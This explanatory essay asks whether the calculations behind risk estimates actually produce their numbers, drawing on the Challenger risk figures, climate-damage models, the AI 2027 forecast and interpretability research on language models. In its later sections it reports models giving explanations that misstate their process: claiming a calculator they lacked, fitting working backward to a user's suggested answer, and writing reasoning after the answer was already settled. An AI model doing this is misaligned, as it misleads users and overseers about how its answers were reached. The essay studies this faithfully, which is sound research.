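# Do the Calculations Behind AI Risk Estimates Produce the Numbers?

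## What does it mean for a calculation to be a veneer on a judgment?

When someone asks a large language model, a computer program that produces text, how likely an event is, it often gives a percentage and a short calculation that appears to lead to it. The calculation may have produced the percentage, or it may be a quantitative veneer, which means numbers or formulas that make a judgment look calculated although they did not determine it. People presented judgments as calculations long before language models existed, but with a model, the same program writes both the working and the answer in one continuous stream of text.

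Suppose someone asks a model for the chance that a hospital loses backup power next year. The model puts the chance of a grid outage at 0.30, the chance that the generator fails to start at 0.10, and the chance that nobody repairs it in time at 0.50. It then multiplies these to get 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.015, or 1.5%. That 1.5% is a stated probability, meaning one the model writes out in words or digits.

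The model could have produced this line in several ways. The estimate may be calculated, meaning the model chose each factor separately and multiplied them to get a total that had not been fixed beforehand. It may be fitted, meaning the model started with 1.5% and chose factors whose product matches it. Or the factors and the total may all come from the same impression that the risk is small, which the question suggests because grids fail occasionally and hospitals maintain their generators. In that case, the model derived neither the total from the factors nor the factors from the total.

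The arithmetic doesn't show whether the model calculated the total from the factors or chose the factors to fit the total. Many sets of factors give the same result. For example, 0.25 × 0.12 × 0.50 and 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.25 both equal 0.015. For any two probabilities whose product is at least 0.015, there is a third that brings the total to exactly 0.015. Checking the multiplication therefore confirms only that the model multiplied correctly. An estimate can also involve both processes. An impression of "a percent or two" might guide the choice of factors, and the multiplication might then determine whether the answer is 1.5% or 1.8%.

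### How a model writes an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To produce each new token, it passes the preceding text through a stack of layers, and the intermediate numbers inside those layers are its activations. The last layer gives every possible next token a probability. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. These token probabilities are different from the stated probability. If the model gives the digit "1" a token probability of 0.6 at the start of its answer, that 0.6 describes the wording of the reply, not the generators. A stated confidence is a stated probability that the model's own answer is correct.

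Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the intermediate text that a model produces before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a right triangle whose legs measure 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that 25 + 144 = 169, takes the root to get 13, and adds the three sides to get a perimeter of 30 cm. Writing such steps can help the model reach the answer. A standard model performs a fixed amount of computation per token, as the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) explains, so some problems with many successive steps exceed what it can do in one pass. Writing a step down gives the model another pass, in which it can use the earlier result. To find half of 0.30 × 0.10, for example, a model that has already written the product, 0.03, only has to halve it.

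A model may settle on an answer before it writes the reasoning, even though the answer appears last. Each token depends on all the text before it, so the answer can draw on the question directly as well as on the reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) distinguishes the path from the prompt through the reasoning to the answer from a shortcut that goes straight from the prompt to the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term "pre-committed answer" for one that the shortcut has settled before the reasoning begins. The hospital sum is so small that a model may well not need the written steps to do it.

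The transcript would look the same whether the model calculated the number or settled on it first, so researchers need other tests. They can force an answer by making the model skip its written reasoning and reply at once. They can also use a probe, a small classifier that reads information from a model's activations without changing the model (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*). If a probe could recover "about 1.5%" from the activations before the model had written its first factor, it would be harder to believe that the calculation produced the number.

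### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes the process that actually produced the answer, and plausible if people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insisted on keeping the two separate. They gave the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge wrongly takes a convincing explanation for the program's real reasoning, the result may be worse than having no explanation. They also argued that people cannot assess faithfulness by reading the explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge it would not need the explanation.

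Barez and colleagues break faithfulness into four conditions, which the hospital example makes concrete:

- *Causal relevance*: changing a step should matter. If someone changes the generator's 0.10 to 0.20 and the model still concludes 1.5%, that factor was idle.
- *Causal dependence*: the conclusion should rest on the steps and not on some other cause that they conceal.
- *Completeness*: the text should disclose every critical influence. If the prompt mentioned a consultant's earlier figure of 1.5% and the model leaned on it, the calculation should include that fact.
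- *Soundness*: the steps should meet proper standards of reasoning.

Soundness fits awkwardly with the other three conditions. Barez and colleagues say it is not strictly required, since a model can itself reason badly, yet they also call the four conditions jointly necessary. Soundness is better left out when the question is where a number came from, because an account of a bad calculation can still be accurate. Faithfulness also does not require the model to write down every internal operation, only the ones that mattered.

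Jia and colleagues use a partly different set of conditions. They call written reasoning sufficient if it determines the answer. A multiplication always meets this condition, because the factors fix the product however they were chosen. This is why calculations are such persuasive explanations. Reasoning is necessary if the answer changes when someone alters the reasoning. Necessity separates reasoning from rationalization, and a transcript alone cannot establish it.

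Risk estimates pose a difficulty that school mathematics doesn't, because the model supplies the inputs itself. In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) contrast a causal chain, in which the question leads to the reasoning and the reasoning to the answer, with a common cause, in which the question gives rise to both and the reasoning merely explains a belief already in place. They distinguish the two by testing whether the answer depends on the reasoning. That test is nearly enough for the triangle, because the question supplies the 5 and the 12. In the hospital estimate, however, the model might choose 0.30, 0.10 and 0.50 because they reach 1.5%, and then really multiply them. Changing one factor would still change the total, so the estimate would pass as a causal chain even though its factors were fitted. A calculation therefore produces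 its total only if the total depends on the factors and the factors don't depend on a total already in place.

Few calculations are likely to be purely veneer or purely the source of the number. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, expect a model's behavior to mix reasoning and explaining, and Jacovi and Goldberg had already called for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, point out that nobody can observe a model's internal reasoning directly, so they rely on visible signs of trouble such as skipped steps, and the hospital line skips no steps. Tests for faithfulness are proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that they rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

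### Rationalization

A rationalization is an explanation that a person or program composes to fit an answer reached in another way. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Bottom Line* illustrates this with two sealed boxes, one of which holds a diamond. A clever arguer, paid by box B's owner, first writes at the bottom of a page that box B contains the diamond, then fills the lines above with favorable signs, such as a blue stamp. A curious inquirer lists the signs on both boxes and only then writes an estimate of 85% for box B. The inquirer would have written a different number if the signs had been different, so the 85% is evidence about the diamond. The arguer's conclusion depended on the client instead, so it is evidence about who paid. In a companion essay, *Rationalization*, Yudkowsky calls the inquirer's procedure a forward flow from evidence and the arguer's a backward flow from the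 conclusion.

Philosophers often use "rationalization" more narrowly. In *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) say it requires a distorting factor, such as self-interest, that makes a person favor a conclusion and then biases the search for reasons. Without such a factor, looking for reasons after the fact is often permissible. The wider sense suits language models better because it requires no claim about motives. A fitted calculation is a rationalization whatever made 1.5% the target. One of their diagnostic tests still applies, which is whether the person would have kept roughly the same confidence if the justification had not been available. If a model were told to leave generator failures out of its working and reached 1.5% again using fuel deliveries and staffing, that would look suspicious. It would not be proof, since a sound estimate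 should also hold up when one way of reaching it is removed.

*Against the Bottom Line*, a reply to Yudkowsky, defends writing the conclusion first. It argues that people usually reach conclusions by intuition and then look for an argument, and that the harm comes when they stop checking too early because they like the result. I think this is right about people, and it allows for a calculation fitted to a conclusion to be useful. If a model started from 1.5% but dropped it because no credible factors would produce that number, the calculation would have been informative.

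A reader's comment on *The Bottom Line* gives an example in which the argument only partly corrects a number chosen in advance. Someone tentatively writes down 65 when unbiased reasoning would have given 45, and the argument moves the final figure to 55.

### Calibration and coherence

None of this settles whether 1.5% is a good estimate, and neither can one event, since a hospital keeping its power is consistent with both 1.5% and 15%. Researchers therefore judge many forecasts together. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they put at 70% occur. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) defines perfect calibration as E[Y | Z] = Z, where Z is the predicted probability and Y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not.

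Suppose a model assigns a probability of 20% to five events, two of which happen, and 80% to five others, four of which happen. Expected calibration error groups forecasts of similar probability into bins, finds the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the observed frequency, and takes the average of these gaps, weighted by each bin's share of the forecasts. The error here is 5/10 × |0.40 − 0.20| + 5/10 × |0.80 − 0.80| = 0.10.

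The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, (1/N) Σ (p − y)², and lower is better. In the 20% group, the two events that happen add (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 each and the other three add 0.04 each. In the 80% group, the four events that happen add 0.04 each and the other adds 0.64. The sum is 2.20, and dividing by ten gives 0.22. Brier (1950) devised the score for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. His version adds the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2, while the usual modern version for yes-or-no events runs from 0 to 1.

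Expected calibration error and the Brier score measure different things. Six of the ten events happened, so a forecaster who said 60% every time would have an expected calibration error of zero without showing which events were more likely. That forecaster's Brier score would be 0.24, slightly worse than the model's 0.22. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) warns that measures that use bins have this weakness, and adds that the Brier score usually stays above zero even when forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

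Binning can hide errors in forecasts of small risks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which evaluates models' forecasts of real events, uses ten bins. If the bins are equally wide, forecasts of 1.5% and 8.5% fall in the same one. Suppose a model gave 100 events a 1.5% chance and 100 others an 8.5% chance, and five in each group happened. The bin would have an average forecast of 5% and a frequency of 5%, so it would show no calibration error. The Brier score also penalizes such errors very little. If an event's true probability is 3%, a forecast of 1.5% halves the risk but worsens the score on average by only 0.015², or 0.000225, compared with a forecast of 3%.

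A set of probabilities is coherent if they agree with one another under the rules of probability. The chance that an event happens and the chance that it does not must add up to 1. A narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that contains it, so a model that gives 1.5% for the hospital's full sequence of failures cannot coherently give 1% for an outage in which the generator fails to start. When a model multiplies probabilities to estimate the chance of a sequence, each factor after the first must be conditional on the earlier events. The 0.10 must therefore be the chance that the generator fails to start during an outage, not during a routine test. Coherence does not show how a model arrived at its estimate, because a model can choose 1.5% first and then pick factors that multiply to it.

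### Accuracy, internal basis and derivation

Accuracy is how well the stated probability matches the world, and calibration and the Brier score help assess it. Both use only forecasts and outcomes, so a 1.5% produced by a calculation scores the same as a 1.5% whose calculation was fitted to it afterwards. Internal basis is whether the stated probability reflects an assessment held in the model's activations. For example, the activations might distinguish hospitals with new generators from hospitals with failing ones while the model writes 1.5% for both. Derivation is whether the working shown beside the number produced it. A calculation is a veneer if it did not produce the number, regardless of the number's accuracy or internal basis.

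An intuitive estimate can therefore be good. An engineer who has looked after hospital generators for thirty years might say "one or two percent" with no working and be well calibrated. If a colleague later added three factors to make the figure look better in a report, the factors would be a veneer, but the estimate would be no worse. A calculated estimate can also be bad. Suppose that most grid outages come from storms, that the same storms flood the generator room, and that the chance of a failed start during an outage is therefore 0.30 instead of 0.10. The true product is then 4.5%. A model that estimated each factor separately, multiplied them correctly and reported exactly what it did could still give a third of the true figure.

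## How have people presented judgment as calculation?

People who present a judgment as a calculation often leave other evidence of where the number came from, such as testimony, earlier drafts and computer code. Such evidence exists for three well-known cases: NASA's estimate of the risk of a Space Shuttle flight, economists' estimates of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide, and a 2025 forecast of when AI would surpass human programmers. Judgment shaped the numbers in a different way in each case, and checking the arithmetic would not have revealed it in any of them.

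### The Space Shuttle

The shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. In his appendix to the official accident report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers the lower ones. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

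Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had started from the record of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, since new designs fail more often. Careful inspection and selection of parts might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable. These adjustments are also judgments, but they start from a count, and a reader can see how much each one changes the figure.

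NASA officials objected that the record came from rockets without crews. They wrote in 1985 that because the shuttle carried people, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. Testimony to Congress in 1986 suggests that it meant the probability ought to be close to 1. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed*, NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, said that the agency used engineering judgment, not calculations, to reach a "design objective" of one booster failure in 100,000 uses. A design objective describes what engineers are trying to build, and it becomes an estimate only when somebody has evidence that they succeeded.

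At the same hearing, a federal panel that reviewed launches carrying nuclear material put the risk of a booster failure at 1 in 1,000. Its analysts had used the failure rates of 1,903 earlier solid-fuel rocket launches. One of the panel's chairmen, Colonel John Joyce, told Congress that "we couldn't stretch the historical data" to reach NASA's number.

NASA did have a reason to distrust such calculations. Silveira said the analysts had ignored advances in design, and that similar estimates for the Apollo moon program were "so pessimistic that we threw away the study." Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, explain that the Apollo analysts had entered deliberately cautious failure rates for the subsystems instead of average ones. The effect of this caution compounds across subsystems. If a mission needs ten independent subsystems to work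 and each has a 1% chance of failing, it succeeds about 90% of the time. If an analyst enters 5% for each to be safe, the estimate drops to about 60%. NASA turned away from the method even though the fault was in the inputs.

NASA's experts put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000, and its managers gave the same figure for an engine failure and for the loss of the whole vehicle. These figures are inconsistent unless the boosters and engines always fail together, because a shuttle that can be lost through either is riskier than either alone. The repetition would make sense if 1 in 100,000 were a standard that people applied to whatever part they were discussing.

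In Physics Today (1988), Feynman described asking three engineers and a manager to write down the chance that the engines would cause a flight to fail. All three engineers wrote roughly 1 in 200. The manager wrote "Cannot quantify" and listed the studies, checks and experience that determine reliability. When Feynman pressed him for a number, he said he was 100 percent confident, then admitted it was slightly less, and finally put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000. He did not derive that number from anything on his list.

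A formal analysis could also present expert opinion as a calculated result. Before the accident, NASA paid for several small risk studies and required the analysts to use its experts' opinions as data, alongside the limited flight record. Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that those experts put the risk of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000 without any formal analysis to support it. The studies then estimated the risk of losing the shuttle at about one in several thousand per flight. The analysts may have combined their inputs correctly, but their results partly reflected the opinions NASA had required them to use.

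Later analysts got very different answers. NASA had to fund an independent study before it could launch the plutonium-powered Galileo spacecraft, and in 1989 that study gave a median risk of 1 in 78. A fuller analysis in 1995 put the risk between 1 in 76 and 1 in 230, and The New York Times gives the consultant's estimate from that year as 1 in 145. NASA could also learn things from the new calculations that it had not put into them. Paté-Cornell and Dillon describe a study of the shuttle's heat-protection tiles in which 15% of the tiles accounted for 85% of the risk of an accident from tile failure, so inspectors could check those tiles first.

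The shuttle program ended in 2011 with two losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If the risk had been a constant 1 in 100, the chance of losing at least two shuttles in 135 flights would have been about 39%. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million. The risk actually changed over time, and *Shuttle Risk Progression*, a NASA analysis, recalculated it at earlier milestones using the agency's later risk model and 30 years of flights. The record rules out the managers' figure, but we can't tell from it which of the estimates near 1 in 100 was best.

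### Economic models of climate damage

Integrated assessment models combine a simplified model of the climate with a simplified model of the economy. Emissions raise the temperature, higher temperatures reduce output, and the model adds up the losses over time. Governments have used these models to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage in dollars from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. *Climate Change Policy*, by the economist Robert Pindyck (2013), called them "close to useless" for analyzing policy. In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, Pindyck (2015) wrote that even that description was generous. He argued that the models give a "veneer of scientific legitimacy" to what is essentially the modeler's opinion.

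Pindyck's main example is the discount rate, which sets how much less a future loss counts than a present one. Most damage from today's emissions lies decades away, so the rate strongly affects estimates of its present cost. A loss of $100 a century from now counts as 76 cents today at a rate of 5% a year, and as $37 at 1%. William Nordhaus used a fairly high rate and estimated the social cost of carbon at $11 per ton. Nicholas Stern used a low rate and recommended policies that imply more than $200. Their models differed, but Pindyck attributes most of the gap to the rates. A US government working group chose 3%, a middling rate that all its members could accept, and got about $33.

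The models also need a damage function, a formula for how much output the economy loses at each temperature. Nordhaus's model multiplies output by 1/(1 + aT + bT²), where T is the warming in degrees Celsius and a and b are constants. Pindyck says that no theory or data supports this formula, and that replacing T² with T³ would be equally arbitrary. Suppose, for illustration, that a is zero and that b is set separately in each formula to give a 3% loss at 3 degrees. At 6 degrees, the squared version gives a loss of 11% and the cubed version 20%. Economists have some idea of the damage at 3 degrees but almost none at 6. Pindyck thinks that catastrophic warming should drive the policy, so the difference at high temperatures matters most to him.

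Unlike the NASA managers, these modelers do calculate their outputs, so changing the discount rate changes the answer. Pindyck's evidence about how they chose their inputs is weaker than his language. He shows that a modeler who wanted a high or low number could easily get one, but not that Nordhaus or Stern worked backward from a number they wanted. There are respectable arguments for both of their discount rates. One side uses the rates seen in financial markets, while the other argues that it is wrong to discount the welfare of future generations so heavily. The public sees this ethical disagreement as one between $11 and $200, which makes it look as if one of the economists measured something badly.

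Nordhaus himself had made a similar complaint about computer models of the early 1970s, which seemed to show that the world would soon run out of resources and that its economies would then collapse. He and others pointed out that the models did little more than assume these outcomes and attach growth rates to them. Pindyck thinks people trusted the models largely because it took a computer to solve them.

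Pindyck says the economists Gilbert Metcalf, James Stock and John Weyant might find his verdict too harsh, and he sets out the case for the models. Every model simplifies, and climate policy involves too many interacting quantities to analyze without one. Modelers can handle uncertainty with Monte Carlo simulation, in which they give each uncertain input a range of values with probabilities attached, draw from those ranges thousands of times and report the spread of results. And if the alternative is to ask experts, they already have models in their heads and might as well write them down.

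Pindyck replies that Monte Carlo simulation still depends on a guess, since someone must choose the probabilities. He had tried three plausible distributions for future warming, with the same mean and variance, and they implied very different amounts that people should pay to avoid it. In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Robert Pindyck on climate change models* (2018), he says the models do help people understand how the climate and the economy interact, provided nobody oversells them to policymakers.

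His alternative is to ask experts openly about the worst outcomes. They might say that in 50 years, without new policies, there is a 20% chance of losing 10% of output, a 10% chance of losing 30% and a 5% chance of losing 50%. The expected loss is 2 + 3 + 2.5 = 7.5% of output. Converting that loss into present dollars and dividing it by the tons of emissions the world must cut to avoid those outcomes gives a rough social cost of carbon.

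This does not remove the need for a discount rate. Over 50 years, a 1% rate gives a present value about seven times as large as a 5% rate does. The 20%, 10% and 5% figures are also guesses, and Pindyck accepts that some experts would base theirs on the models he rejects. Still, anyone can see all the guesses in a few lines and argue with them.

### The AI 2027 timeline model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a story about AI becoming superintelligent within a few years, with appendices containing data, graphs and code. In one appendix, Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and others forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, a computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the code and argued that the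 date depended mostly on the shape of a curve the forecasters had chosen.

The forecast starts from measurements by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR estimates an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the AI completes at a given success rate, here 80%. The forecasters took a horizon of 15 minutes in 2025 and projected when it would reach the level they thought a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic set that level at a month and a half and Lifland at ten years.

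The forecasters used two main curves. In the exponential one, the horizon doubles every 4.5 months. In the "superexponential" one, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so the doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65 and so on. Each forecaster gave the superexponential curve a probability of roughly 40%, and Lifland later gave it 45%. The superexponential curve's doubling times form a geometric series that sums to 4.5/0.10 = 45 months. After *t* months the horizon is 15 minutes × (1 − *t*/45)^−6.58, which becomes infinite at 45 months.

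titotal pointed out that the starting horizon has no effect on when this happens. The table gives the time each curve takes to reach ten working years, or about 20,000 hours, before the model adds any speedup from AI helping with research.

| Starting horizon | Exponential curve | Superexponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

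Cutting the starting ability by a factor of 60 billion delays the superexponential forecast by only eight months. A Reddit user ran the real simulation with a starting ability of 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date was still mid-2026. The median moved to 2035, however, so the full forecast was more sensitive to the starting ability than the superexponential curve alone.

The 10% matters far more. If the forecasters had chosen 20%, the horizon would have become infinite after 22.5 months, and with 5%, after 90 months. They gave many of their other inputs a range but fixed this one at 10% without explaining why. According to a graph caption on the project's own website, each doubling gets 15% easier, which would reduce the 45 months to 30.

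METR's measurements didn't determine which curve to use either. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to the 11 available data points, and both matched closely. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months. Across six curves, each with a plausible case for which data to trust, the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder ranged from within a year to never.

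The forecasters preferred another method, which began with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR had also built. Their write-up showed an S-shaped curve, fitted to past scores, which implied that AI would match the best human experts between early 2026 and early 2027. But titotal read the code and found that it didn't include the curve. Each forecaster had instead entered a range by hand, September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. This is the clearest case of judgment presented as calculation, though Lifland said that the curve had informed the ranges. titotal first called the write-up false on this point, then apologized after finding the ranges in one of its tables, but still thought it misleading.

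Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, replied in detail. They accepted several errors and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They defended the use of judgment, and on RE-Bench they had a good argument. A curve fitted to the scores alone leveled off at about 0.5, which they knew was too low because METR's reference solutions already scored 1.0.

Their defense of the superexponential curve is less convincing. They argued that going from tasks of 100 years to tasks of 1,000 years is probably much easier than going from one day to ten, because long tasks need few skills that shorter ones don't. That may be true, and it would be a reason to expect some acceleration, but it doesn't justify the specific figure of 10% per doubling. They conceded that they had chosen the function fairly arbitrarily. They also said that someone who ruled out this kind of acceleration but accepted the rest of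 the model would still put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 above 10%.

Lifland had revised the model before the critique appeared. The new version allowed the 10% to vary, and it moved his median dates to 2029 and 2030 under the two methods, roughly two years later than before. It still gave a 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. It also raised the probability that growth would become superexponential at some point to about 90%, and titotal saw no new justification for the increase. After the critique, Lifland agreed to remove one argument for the superexponential curve that, if valid, counted against it. He and Kokotajlo also acknowledged that a graph they had shared widely did not represent typical runs of the model.

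Kokotajlo's account of the project's history only partly supports the charge that the modeling was a veneer. He said that the team first chose 2027 because it was his own median, which he had reached through general arguments and a crude early version of one of the models. Before publication, further modeling and new evidence moved his median to 2028. The team kept the story in 2027 because rewriting it would have been a lot of work and he still thought 2027 was the single most likely year. The published model therefore did not produce the date in the title, but it was not purely for show, because it helped change the mind of the person who had chosen that date.

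### How the judgment drops out of sight

A target can pass for an estimate when people adjust the test until the target is met. Feynman found this happening with the shuttle's engines. NASA originally required two sample engines to run without failure for twice the time it wanted to certify. Then cracks appeared in turbine blades, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA made that the limit. When people objected that this dropped the factor of two, officials answered that one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, and that half of 3,800 is 1,900, so 1,375 was cautious. Two other turbines that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. The officials divided correctly but had picked the turbine that gave the answer they needed.

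Readers can miss an influential input among many unimportant ones. A climate model may contain dozens of equations, and the simpler version of the timeline model had at least nine parameters. A reader who examines them all equally will look only briefly at the discount rate or the 10%. Adding detail makes this worse, since each new equation makes the model look more thorough without improving the decisive guess.

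A calculation's output can also look more precise than its inputs allow. Before the Challenger accident, NASA used a formula to predict how far hot gas would erode the rubber seals in the boosters. It made erosion proportional to heat raised to the power 0.58, an exponent that came from fitting a line to data on a similar material. Some of the data points lay at twice the fitted value and others at half, so the formula could easily be off by a factor of two even before considering its other uncertainties. Feynman had no great objection to the formula itself: "There is nothing much so wrong with this as believing the answer!" The US government's revision of the social cost of carbon from $33 to $39 also suggests more precision than the inputs allow. The revision moved the estimate by $6, but reasonable people disagree about the discount rate by enough to move it by nearly $200.

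Caveats get lost as a number passes from one group to another. The working group that chose the 3% rate never claimed it was correct, but an official who is given the figure "$33 per ton" isn't told that. Similarly, when NASA's engineers gave an opinion about boosters, the next team recorded it as data.

People can present judgment as calculation without being dishonest, since they often misreport the reasons for their own judgments. Feynman could not tell whether NASA's managers believed their figure or were exaggerating to protect their funding.

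### The case for explicit guesses

An estimate made without calculation still rests on judgment, and outsiders could only accept or reject NASA's "engineering judgment" whole. Feynman showed the reasoning behind his own guess, so a reader can quickly change it. The shuttle's main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with only three of the failures in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. Each mission runs an engine for about 500 seconds, so that is 1 in 500 per engine per mission. Someone less optimistic might assume that the recent rate of three failures per 125,000 seconds will continue, which gives 1 in 83. A critic could also add a factor for the fact that not every such failure would destroy a shuttle.

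People can also revise explicit guesses in light of evidence. For years many people at NASA thought that Bayesian methods, which start from a stated degree of belief and update it as data arrive, were too subjective to trust. Paté-Cornell and Dillon answer that a new kind of spacecraft has no large record of flights to rely on instead. They cite a 1990 analysis by Stan Kaplan, which showed that updating on the shuttle's near misses before Challenger could have revealed a much higher risk of failure. A design objective includes no method for updating on such evidence, and NASA officials had treated successful flights with eroded seals as evidence of safety.

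Lifland and Kokotajlo defended their model as the least bad timeline model available and said that publishing it let others see their reasoning and improve on it. titotal's critique partly supports them, because it found a contradiction that nobody could have found if the forecasters had announced only "2027". Using the public code, titotal ran one part of the model backward and found that it implied AI progress was about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%.

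But publishing a model also makes the number more persuasive to people who will never check it. Lifland acknowledged that the forecast lacked a prominent statement of how much it relied on judgment. He had hesitated to add a disclaimer because he worried that some readers would dismiss the forecast as useless, and he admitted that this might be motivated reasoning. His hesitation is hard to reconcile with the case for openness, which depends on readers knowing which parts are guesses. Lifland said that, as far as he knew, almost none of the people who received late drafts of the story had looked at the timelines write-up, and that no reviewer had raised titotal's objections. titotal found the problems in their spare time, after almost a million people had visited the website.

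## When a model shows its working, did that working produce the answer?

titotal could compare the timeline forecast with the code that produced it. A language model has no equivalent code, because its developers don't write its methods. The model acquires them in training, as billions of numerical settings that nobody chose one by one. For simple arithmetic, however, researchers can sometimes follow a calculation inside the model and compare it with the one the model writes down.

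### Tracing arithmetic

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their company, Anthropic. They trained a more readable network to imitate part of the model's internal activity, using 30 million components called features. A feature often responds to something recognizable, such as a number that ends in 6. For each prompt, the researchers drew a graph of which features influenced which on the way to the answer. Because the graph describes the imitation, they then suppressed some of the features in the real model and checked whether its output changed as they expected from the graph.

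When researchers asked the model for 36 + 59, it used two paths at the same time. One estimated the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, and came to roughly 92. The other found only the last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

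That is a correct way to add 36 and 59, but the model hadn't used it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model may have learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people wrote, which describe carrying the 1. But it had to learn to do the addition itself without any such description to copy, so it developed its own method.

The model also uses the last-digit path in other prompts. The same feature for "6 plus 9" was active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960 and had to work out the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998 instead.

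The model explained its addition only after it had answered, so the explanation could not have produced the 95. Lindsey and colleagues also traced three problems in which the working came first. In one, the model needed the square root of 0.64. It took the square root of 64, which is 8, and the graph showed that its answer came from this step. The prompt also contained a suggested answer, but when the researchers changed the suggestion, the model still computed 8 and gave the correct answer.

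In another problem, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. It had no calculator, but it wrote that it had used one and gave a number. The graph showed no sign of a calculation. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model was guessing, but they could not rule out a computation that their method had missed. For example, the model might have favored certain digits because cosines are more often close to 1 or −1 than to 0.

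In the third problem, the model had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5. The user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5, but the cosine of 23,423 radians is actually about 0.755. According to the graph, the model got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the working changed to reach the new one.

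This is a fitted calculation like the one imagined for the hospital. The model had the total first and solved for the missing factor.

These cases show that a model can produce both kinds of working, but not how often it produces each. The tracing method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are all successes. Even in those, the graphs capture a small fraction of what the model computes. The researchers also picked the cosine problems with a clear guess about what they would find, and they could not explain why the model attended to the user's answer at all. Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024, is more than two years old, and newer models may do arithmetic differently or describe it better.

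### Answers that arrive before the reasoning ends

Understanding the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before they answer, can produce thousands of words on a single question. Researchers who study these models usually ask how early in the reasoning the answer was already present, which is a simpler question than how the model reached it.

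*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to identify a model's answer partway through its reasoning. The researchers gave four-option multiple-choice questions to two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. At many points in the reasoning, they used a probe to predict the model's final choice from its activations. They also cut the reasoning off at those points and forced the model to answer. For the third method, they showed the text so far to another model, the monitor, and asked which option, if any, the reasoning had settled on.

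If the written reasoning produces the answer, the probe, the forced answers and the monitor should all improve together. If the model already has its answer when it starts writing, the probe and the forced answers will be right from the start, but the monitor won't be able to identify the answer until the text reveals it. The researchers call this second pattern performative reasoning.

Working that didn't produce the answer was common on MMLU-Redux, a set of questions from 57 subjects that mostly test recall. One question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe was over 90% confident of DeepSeek-R1's final choice before the model had written any reasoning. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence never changed.

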